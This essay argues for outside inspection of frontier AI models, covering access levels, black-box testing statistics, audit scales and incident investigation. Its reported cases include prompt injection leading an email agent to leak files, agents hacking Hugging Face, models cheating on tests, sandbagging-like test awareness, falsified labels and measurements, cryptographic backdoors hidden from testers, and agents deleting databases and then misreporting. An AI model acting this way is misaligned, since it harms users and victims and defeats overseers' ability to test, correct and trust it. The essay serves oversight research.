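# The safety argument for inspecting frontier AI models, their internals and their reasoning

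## What there is to inspect, and why outsiders ask to see it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies build these models and hold most of the information about them, including the numbers that make up each model, the data that shaped those numbers, the text in which the model reasons, and the records of what it did. Everyone else gets the finished product and whatever the company publishes. Many researchers, evaluators and lawmakers think this is too little for safety. They want outsiders to be able to examine a model's internals and how it was made, especially after something has gone wrong. The demand has become more pressing since July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing internally spent days hacking the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gives one outside account of that attack in *Brief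 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### One agent, one task

An AI agent carries out tasks by using software, for example to open files, run code or send messages. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction to find confidential files and send them to an outside address. This invented example resembles EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses as its case study. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

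The run begins with a prompt, the text that goes into the model. The worker typed one line of it. The scaffolding, ordinary program code around the model, adds the rest: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools, and later the contents of the emails. The model turns all this text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. This arithmetic uses weights, which are numbers fixed by training and are the same for every user and task. The numbers the model computes along the way for a particular input are its activations. The final result is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and the arithmetic starts again.

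The model often starts by writing a chain of thought, in which it reasons before it answers or acts. A chain of thought is "raw" if complete and "summarised" if the company has rewritten it for users. The model then writes a tool call, a line in an agreed format that the scaffolding recognises and executes, in this case by opening the mailbox. The scaffolding adds the emails, including the hidden instruction, to the prompt, and the cycle repeats. If the agent follows the hidden instruction, it fetches a confidential file, sends it to the stranger, and then produces a good summary of the mail, which is the only output the worker sees.

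If the company keeps logs, each step leaves an entry with a time, a user or session identifier and the model's version. The transcript is the whole record of the run, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Company policy determines how long it is kept, if at all. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Logs normally leave out activations. To recover them, an investigator has to run the same version of the model again on the same text, so a complete record of the inputs matters even to someone who cares only about the internals.

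### What lies behind the run

The transcript covers a few minutes, but the agent's tendencies formed before the task began. Evidence about them is in the training data, the feedback that people or other models gave during training, and the checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at successive points in training. Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour first appeared. Other sources include change logs, source code, internal test results, minutes of decisions, and staff who remember the reasons for those decisions.

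Ezell and colleagues discuss two incidents from 2025 in which users would have seen odd answers from a chatbot, but the companies attributed them to different kinds of causes. In April, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI's tentative explanation was that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had caused the problem in combination. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to a change in the system prompt, the written instructions given to the model.

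### Four kinds of access

Inspectors differ in how much of this they can access. The usual terms for these levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added "outside-the-box" for everything that surrounds the model.

| Access | What the inspector gets | What that allows in the email case |
|---|---|---|
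| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs, nothing more | Send many emails with hidden instructions and count the leaks |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some inner information, such as word probabilities or the raw chain of thought | Read the reasoning that came before the agent sent the file |
| White-box | Can examine or alter weights and activations | Train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, to test whether the model registered the instruction as a stranger's |
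| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results, staff | Find out whether the developer had trained against such attacks, and how its own tests had gone |

Outside-the-box access is independent of white-box access, since a person can have either the documents or the weights without the other. A useful halfway arrangement, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, lets the inspector run any analysis on the model through an interface but not copy the weights.

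Authors define these levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues count a limited view of activations as grey-box, and so does *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), whereas the definitions in the table put any direct reading of activations under white-box access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include training data in white-box access, but Casper and colleagues treat it as outside-the-box. Readers therefore learn little from an evaluator's statement that it had "grey-box access" unless the evaluator also lists what it could see.

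How the company uses and distributes the model also matters. Companies release some models to the public, as products or paid services. They use others only internally, for research or testing, and outsiders cannot prompt those. Internal models can still do harm outside the company, as Hugging Face found. Brundage and colleagues expect that developers may keep certain dangerous systems for internal use, or offer versions with fewer guardrails only to selected customers. Tests of the public product would not cover either.

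The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines. Anyone can download, run and examine a model with open weights, so everyone has white-box access to it from the day of release. However, the download doesn't include the training data or the company's documents, and Perrigo (2026) points out in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that users can sometimes strip out the guardrails. Perrigo reported in July 2026 that open models were commonly estimated to be three to six months behind the closed frontier. The dispute over inspection is therefore mostly about closed models.

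### Who asks, and what they want to know

Regulators want to know whether a company is meeting its legal duties and whether its own account is complete. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Union, gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against their providers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents got into other organisations' systems. Its requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. Euronews reported that the Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according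 to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

A court has a narrower interest in what happened between a particular system and a particular person, and whether the company took reasonable care. Survivors of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI for negligence, as are victims' families and the provincial government. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, apart from narrow redactions such as advice on weapons. OpenAI had fought to keep the conversations sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge considered a central issue in the case to be how the chatbot responded to a user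 who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

Victims ask much the same thing as courts, but earlier and with less power to get an answer. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reports that the victim's estate alleges OpenAI refuses to provide the full chat logs. Companies can be victims too. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* reports that after the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive called on OpenAI to release complete traces of the models' activity. Victims want to know what was done and who is responsible, and Hugging Face presumably also wanted to know how the attackers got in.

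Contracted evaluators get access by agreement with the developer, and the agreement usually fixes their questions. At OpenAI, METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had seven questions to investigate, including what the agents did and in what order, how they worked together, and why they joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. METR took no payment, so "contracted" here refers to the terms of access. Those terms can include a redaction right, which lets the company remove material from the outsider's report before publication. They can also make someone an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Auditors, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, would have the broader job of checking whether the company's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet the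 relevant standards.

Independent researchers have no such agreement. They tend to care less about single incidents than about patterns, such as whether a whole class of models obeys hidden instructions and under what conditions. They work mostly with public products and documents.

### The argument in four premises

Engineers, like Brundage and colleagues, use "safety case" to mean a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe. The phrase can also mean the safety argument for transparency, which holds that outsiders must be able to inspect frontier models. The following four premises make up this second argument.

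1. The same output can have several causes. In the email case, the model may have failed to tell the stranger's hidden text from the worker's request, or it may have told them apart and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues leave both possibilities open for EchoLeak, because the public advisories omit the details that would decide between them. Good behaviour is ambiguous too. A model may pass a test because it is harmless, or because of evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is under test. This premise would lose much of its force if investigators who had only inputs and outputs regularly reached the same diagnosis as investigators who had everything.

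2. Responsibility and repair depend on the cause. If a filter in the scaffolding missed the malicious email, its programmers can fix the filter. A model that cannot separate commands from content probably needs more training, and only someone who controls the weights can provide that. If the agent had access to files that the task never called for, the customer who set its permissions may share the blame. Suppose, though, that one blunt remedy, such as barring agents from writing to unknown addresses, worked about as well whatever the cause. Or suppose a legislature made developers liable for every leak, with or without fault. The cause would then matter a good deal less.

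3. Reasoning, internals and records carry evidence of the cause. One OpenAI agent laid out in its chain of thought a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code, an example that Ezell and colleagues take from earlier research. They also cite findings that the written reasoning does not always match the process behind the answer, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. The way to find out how much the evidence is worth is to act on it: take the cause that the transcript or the activations suggest, remove it, and run the agent again. If the behaviour usually stayed the same, the premise would be in trouble.

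4. Developers have an interest in the interpretation of that evidence, so others must see it. A company that decides whether its own product is too risky to sell has what Brundage and colleagues call a structural conflict of interest, and they describe pressure on safety teams to sign off early. Openness after an incident can also be partial. When OpenAI published its technical report on the July attack, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote about what the company had still not disclosed. The evidence against this premise would be a run of cases in which developers and outsiders worked separately from the same records and came to the same findings, embarrassing ones included. It would also suffer if outsiders turned out to depend so heavily on the developer's goodwill that their conclusions leaned the same way.

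The argument supports showing the evidence to somebody competent other than the developer, but not necessarily to everybody. Transcripts contain users' private messages, and Brundage and colleagues think many details of a company's security should remain confidential. They favour having auditors examine such material under restrictions and publish their conclusions. Hugging Face's request for complete traces goes considerably further and would need an additional argument.

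## Working out what black-box testing can and cannot show

A tester with black-box access to the email agent can send it thousands of messages with hidden instructions and count how often it leaks a file. If it never does, the tester can use statistics to quickly estimate how often it might still leak in real use, but the estimate rests on assumptions that tests of frontier models rarely meet.

### What a clean run of tests rules out

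If the agent leaks with probability p on each test and the tests are independent, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

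A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 3,000 failures in 10 million runs. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, contains figures to practise on. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. When the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, so the upper bound on the rate is 0.015%. Without that explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, which gives a direct estimate of 0.17%, with a 95% interval of about 0.10% to 0.27%. A tester who stopped after 300 runs without the explanation would more likely than not have seen no false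 labels.

Test suites usually provide less evidence than their size suggests, because many of the tests are near-copies. For example, 10,000 tests might consist of 100 variants each of 100 scenarios. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. That leaves the equivalent of 917 independent tests and raises the bound from 0.03% to about 0.33%. If all the variants of a scenario always give the same result, there are effectively only 100 tests and the bound is 3%. Some suites are much narrower. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), describes a suite of many similar variants of three scenarios. Apollo's 20,000 clean runs all came from one task.

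The grader matters too. If the person or program that checks the runs catches only half of the leaks, the bound doubles.

A harder problem is that tests are not a random sample of real use. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises and placed an easier, forbidden target nearby. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, but Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran Astra through simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into outside open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Two tests of a similar temptation gave rates of 0% and 12%, and neither is the rate in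 real use. OpenAI warns in the card that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

Testing can also overestimate how often ordinary users will see failures, because testers often pick hard cases on purpose. Either way, the 3/n rule covers only situations like the ones tested, and incidents can show how much the tests left out. In the card for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

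### The argument of Casper and colleagues

More tests would shrink the statistical part of the problem, but Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of the problem would remain however many queries a tester sent. At the time, the publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had given auditors only black-box access and, at most, some documentation.

Casper and colleagues argue that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box testers must guess which ones matter and will miss failures that the usual test sets don't reach. These testers also cannot separate the model from the filters around it. Their results depend on how they word their queries, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's behaviour on them without fixing the flaw. Explanations drawn from outputs alone, including the model's own, often misstate the cause. A black-box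 tester who does find a fault can suggest little beyond further training on the examples that failed. Casper and colleagues concluded that white-box and outside-the-box access allow far more scrutiny, and that auditors should always disclose what access they had.

The two results for Astra support the point about guessing inputs. The point about filters has become more pressing. According to a Hacker News commenter's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two share the same weights, but classifiers in Fable 5 detect restricted biology and cybersecurity tasks and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If so, someone who sends such a task to Fable 5 through the public product is testing Opus 4.8. The findings about written reasoning that Ezell and colleagues cite are consistent with the 2024 paper's point about explanations.

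The complaint about repairs looks weaker now. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker that writes malicious instructions into documents and web pages, like the hidden text in the email. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of such attacks that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. When the security company Gray Swan was given 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Training on failures has evidently helped a good deal, though repeated attempts still sometimes succeed.

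### Triggers that no tester can find

The strictest proof that queries have limits concerns backdoors, which Casper and colleagues mention only in passing. A backdoor makes a model misbehave whenever a hidden trigger is present. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can add one to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that no feasible amount of querying will reveal it.

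The construction uses a digital signature, a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The developer makes the model check whether one part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the developer wants; otherwise, it answers normally. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the doctored model differs from the unaltered one, and modern cryptography depends on nobody being able to do that in any reasonable time.

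The theorem assumes that secure signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and can only send queries, and that inputs are long enough to hide a signature in. The theorem covers only backdoors that somebody planted deliberately, so it does not imply that accidental faults are equally hard to find. The proof concerns classifiers, but a developer could put the same signature check in the ordinary code around a language model, and a black-box tester could not tell the difference.

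The 3/n rule still holds here, but it bounds the average failure rate on random inputs, which is the wrong measure whenever someone hostile chooses the inputs. That rate is close to zero in this case, even though the person with the key can cause a failure at will.

White-box access would expose a poorly hidden backdoor, but an inspector could still miss a well-hidden one. In the same paper, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors for certain simple kinds of model that stay hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. This result depends on further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

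### Models that recognise the test

A backdoor requires a malicious actor, but evaluation awareness can undermine a test even if everyone at the company is honest. Apollo Research (2026) gives evaluation awareness as a reason why outside evaluators need deeper access.

Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts from tests and real use, and had 12 models answer up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a production setting. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that called it a test. A randomly chosen test transcript outscored a randomly chosen real one with a probability between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies outperformed that company's older ones.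 The paper treats these results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without prompting, but that holds only if the models answered honestly, which the study did not test.

It is harder to establish how often models notice, without being prompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Apollo's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, while the summary of a talk by Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gives 1–2% for the same model. The gap presumably comes from different tests and ways of counting, so rates from different reports may not be comparable.

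Comparisons within one set of tests are more reliable, and they show a rise in how often models mention being evaluated. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days with the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. That conclusion applies to the 20,000 runs without a false label.

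The model's text also doesn't always show when it is aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, reports that measurements of the model's activations suggested awareness in 6.5% of turns where the output gave no sign of it. Awareness appeared in the text alone in 0.8%. For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the system card for giving little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

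*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside experiment on a closely related model, Claude Fable 5.2. peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line at the start saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work, and peralice chose the change in wording that had seemed most telling in earlier tests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. Anthropic found a similar effect when it suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to the system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

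Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that test design should allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. As a crude version of this, suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other n × (1 − a) tests are evidence about real use, so the bound becomes 3 / (n × (1 − a)). With 10,000 tests and no failures, 90% recognition raises the bound from 0.03% to 0.3%. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound. A black-box tester has no reliable way to measure a.

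Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse behaved than it is, as well as better. UK AISI found that Astra often considered that its hacking environment might be simulated. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were fake, those 60 runs would be much weaker evidence of danger. But such a belief offers limited reassurance, since UK AISI notes that in earlier real incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting out of bounds. Awareness can also inflate ability scores. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure facts on the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

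Anthropic responded by withholding the full results of the Haiku 4.5 suite that Willison quotes, because the model had recognised all three scenarios as tests and the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. OpenAI tried to make the test more like real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had Astra write the next turn with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning then showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases. A judge model asked to pick the genuine continuation chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. This looks like the most promising remedy so far, but it depends on records of real use, which outsiders with black-box access do not have.

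### A developer that answers for the model

Someone who tests a model through an interface sees only the text that the developer's servers send back. The developer could route a known auditor's queries to a safer model, or switch on an extra filter for that account, and the auditor might not be able to tell from the replies.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a simple form of this fraud. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and had a simulated developer sometimes report the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The auditor was a neural network trained to detect these false reports. They varied the auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and its access to the classifier's internals. Access to the internals was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most. Early activations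 still carry a lot of information about the input, so an answer to a different input would not match them.

The experiment differs greatly from an audit of a frontier model. The classifiers were tiny, and the auditor learned from labelled examples of the fraud, which no company would supply. A developer willing to swap whole models could also send the auditor the substitute's activations. Still, the experiment supports Casper and colleagues' complaint that a developer can shape the answers an auditor gets.

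Innocent differences between the tested system and the released one are probably much more common than fraud. Apollo worked with a near-final version of Astra. For its November summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) evaluated a snapshot that it called "Model 3 Early" in a later report. Testers in this position rely on the developer's word that the differences are small. After release, they can repeat a sample of the tests through an ordinary account that the company doesn't know about and compare the answers. This would detect special treatment of the auditor's account, but not a system that reacts to the test questions.

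### Testing only the finished model

Most outside testing before release is done on the final checkpoint or something close to it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this may be too late to detect scheming, by which it means a model pursuing goals its developers do not want and hiding this from them.

The argument depends on two properties that a scheming model may have. It may be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it never does anything visibly terrible while people are watching, and its reasoning may be opaque, so that nobody can tell how it would act in other circumstances. If either property is missing, testers have a chance of detecting the scheming. The final checkpoint may have both properties even if an earlier one schemed clumsily or wrote its plans in plain words, because training could have removed the visible signs and left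 the goal.

Developers may cause this unintentionally. Suppose a company notices alarming reasoning partway through training and adds examples of more benign reasoning. That is a sensible reaction, but if the company does it repeatedly, it is selecting for a model whose reasoning looks clean, and clean reasoning at the end of training is then little evidence that the model is safe.

The limited direct evidence shows that relevant traits change during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of verbalised evaluation awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. OpenAI found that by the end of one phase of reinforcement learning (training by reward), the model reasoned so elaborately in some scenarios about how it would be graded that researchers struggled to say whether it thought it was in an alignment test. Astra's ability to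 control its own chain of thought also grew during this kind of training. None of these cases shows a model that began to scheme and then learned to hide it. Apollo Research says that nobody has yet seen such a model outside experiments, and describes itself as very uncertain. It plans to carry out training-run assessments, so it has an interest in the demand for them.

A simpler reason to start testing earlier is that models can do harm before release. An evaluation of the finished model would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing at intervals across a model's life, for instance when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks.

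This limit comes from current practice, unlike the one in the backdoor theorem. A developer could give outsiders black-box access to checkpoints throughout training, or run their tests on its own machines and send back the results. Apollo thinks the evaluator would also need to read the raw chain of thought, which would make the access grey-box.

### What black-box tests do well

Black-box tests are still worth running, because they have exposed many serious faults. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. A tester can see both in what the model did, without looking inside it. The same is true of Astra's attacks on outside projects in UK AISI's simulation, since recognising malicious code requires no theory of a model's internals.

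Black-box tests are also easy to repeat. Anyone with an account can rerun a published prompt on a public model until the company changes or withdraws the model, whereas hardly anyone can check a measurement made inside a company's offices. The tests cost little compared with negotiating deeper access, although peralice found even a small experiment on Fable 5.2 expensive, and few outsiders could pay for 3 million runs of a long task.

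Independence may be the biggest advantage of black-box tests. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version of the model. Because OpenAI had also shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Nobody at Anthropic had to approve peralice's post, which reported unflattering numbers within days of the model's release. This freedom applies only to public products, because even a black-box tester needs the developer's permission to test a model before release.

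Black-box testers can sometimes measure the weakness that critics see in their method. A tester can find out whether a cue changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing the cue and comparing the results, as peralice did. Anthropic had far better access to its own model, but by cheema's account it reported little about the size of that effect in its card for Mythos 5.2. In another kind of audit, estimating the average difference in a classifier's treatment of two groups, Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and more computing power mattered more than seeing the internals.

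### What the tester may write

One leaked file proves that the email agent can leak files, but thousands of runs without a leak only put an upper bound on how often it does so under the test conditions.

| Result for the email agent | What the tester may write | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| No leaks in 10,000 independent runs | "On emails drawn as described, the leak rate is below 0.03% (95% confidence)" | "The agent does not leak files" |
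| No leaks in 10,000 runs based on three scenarios | "We saw no leaks in these three scenarios" | Any leak rate for email in general |
| No leaks, but the agent mentioned being tested in half the runs | "We saw no leaks; the agent often recognised the test, so this is weak evidence about real use" | "The agent is safe to deploy" |
| Leaks in three runs | "The agent can leak files, and did so on these inputs" | "The agent mistook the stranger's text for the user's" |

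The last row concerns causes. A tester can rule some out by varying the email, for example by moving the hidden instruction or changing its apparent sender, but usually cannot narrow them down to one.

Tests of ability have the opposite asymmetry, because only a success is conclusive. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR wrote that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5" with those tasks. It could report what the model achieved and which mistakes it still made. METR judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, and disclosed that this view also drew on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

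Comparisons between models are often easier to defend than absolute claims, because faults in the test that affect every model equally matter less. For example, Apollo's *Scheming research* page reports no evidence from its testing that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baselines Apollo had tested. Such a comparison is less reliable if the new model recognises tests more often than the old one, as Astra did compared with GPT-5.5, because the new model may look safer for that reason alone.

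The report should also state which version the tester used and through what kind of account, how many distinct scenarios the total covers, where they came from, and how the grader decided what counted as a failure. It should say whether the company could edit or approve the text. METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 begins by disclosing that Anthropic could review and edit it. The summary limits its conclusions to what METR had learned through the interface and from some company information by 23 September, and refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal evidence.

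## Choosing the access that a question needs

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" are too coarse for a reader to judge what an evaluator could have found. In January 2026 two groups published finer scales. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, grades the access an evaluator receives, while Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an auditor's conclusions deserve.

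### Two scales

Charnock and colleagues designed three Access Levels (ALs) with tests of dangerous capabilities in mind, such as skill at cyberattacks. They consider access to the model, information about it and the time allowed separately, then combine all three in each level.

At AL1, the evaluator can query the model and some of its training checkpoints, read the raw chain of thought, and switch the safety filters on or off. The developer also supplies a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It outlines the system prompt, the tools, the safeguards and the topics in the training data as well. AL2 adds word probabilities, the safety filters' responses, and fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples. AL3 adds the model's activations, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.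 The scale gives evaluators at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2 and more at AL3, whereas the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

Charnock and colleagues suggested AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 where the decision to release a model depends on the result. They considered AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, but wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. They also warned against substituting one kind of access for another, since a tester who has the whole training dataset but can only query the model may miss a backdoor. Goyal and colleagues, however, found that access, data and computing power can partly replace one another, depending on the audit.

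Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the company as well as its models. Higher levels require deeper access, but the levels are mainly meant to show readers which errors and deceptions the auditor can rule out. The cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What an auditor may conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests of one system found no glaring problem, such as reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Practice may differ from the documents, and the company may be hiding something |
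| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules in the case examined | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
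| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues thought that only AAL-1 was achievable in January 2026. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Both scales run from queries to white-box access, adding documents and time at higher levels. Both put the raw chain of thought at the lowest level, so their "black-box" access is already grey-box by stricter definitions. They differ on word probabilities, which an auditor gets at AAL-1 but an evaluator gets only at AL2. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) borrows the three ALs but moves the raw chain of thought up to AL2. An evaluator who reports only "AL1 access"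 therefore may or may not have read the raw chain of thought.

More importantly, an AL describes access to a model, while an AAL describes knowledge of a company. Someone with AL3 access could study every activation of one model for six weeks and still know nothing about the company's other models, so they could not reach an AAL-3 conclusion.

Neither scale specifies what an investigator should ask for after an incident, but METR has drawn up its own list for that purpose. The ALs don't include the logs of deployed products. Brundage and colleagues do list system logs and incident reports among the things an auditor may need, and they want serious incidents to trigger reviews. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) offers investigators a more useful starting point by treating an audit as the test of a hypothesis. The auditor almost always needs to be able to query the system,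 and the hypothesis determines what else they need.

### A deleted database

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarises three cases in which AI agents deleted live databases. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly told him that nobody could restore it. In February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club destroyed a database and its automated backups because it relied on an outdated record of what was running. In April an agent at PocketOS found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage holding the company's database.

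Suppose something similar happens to an online shop that uses a coding agent built by a software firm on a closed frontier model. An employee asks the agent to clear out old test data and tells it to leave the live database alone. The agent deletes the live database and reports that the clean-up is finished. The shop has the database log, the software firm has the records of the scaffolding, and the model's developer has the model and its training records.

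| Question | Least access that could answer it | What less access would leave open | Cost or risk of granting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The database log and the agent's tool calls, with times, accounts and model version | Whether the agent's own report is true, and whether someone else deleted the data | Exposes customers' data |
| Was it instructed to do this? | The full text that entered the model at each step, and the agent's permissions | Whether the ban reached the model, and whether a planted instruction did | Exposes the system prompt and private files |
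| Did it know the action was forbidden? | The raw chain of thought; if that never mentions the ban, activations from a rerun | Whether the agent ignored the ban or lost track of it | Reasoning may help competitors copy the model; access to internals raises the risk of theft |
| Does it do this often? | Black-box access to the same version, in a copy of the shop's set-up | Whether this was a freak event | Computing costs; the developer must keep an old version running |
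| Did training reward it? | Grading rules and scored runs from similar training tasks, plus black-box access to checkpoints | Whether the habit came from the rewards or from something else | Reveals how the developer trains its models |
| Will the fix hold? | A description of the fix, and repeated tests of the repaired system | Whether the fix covers anything beyond the original case | Reveals safeguards; long-lasting access needs long-lasting security |

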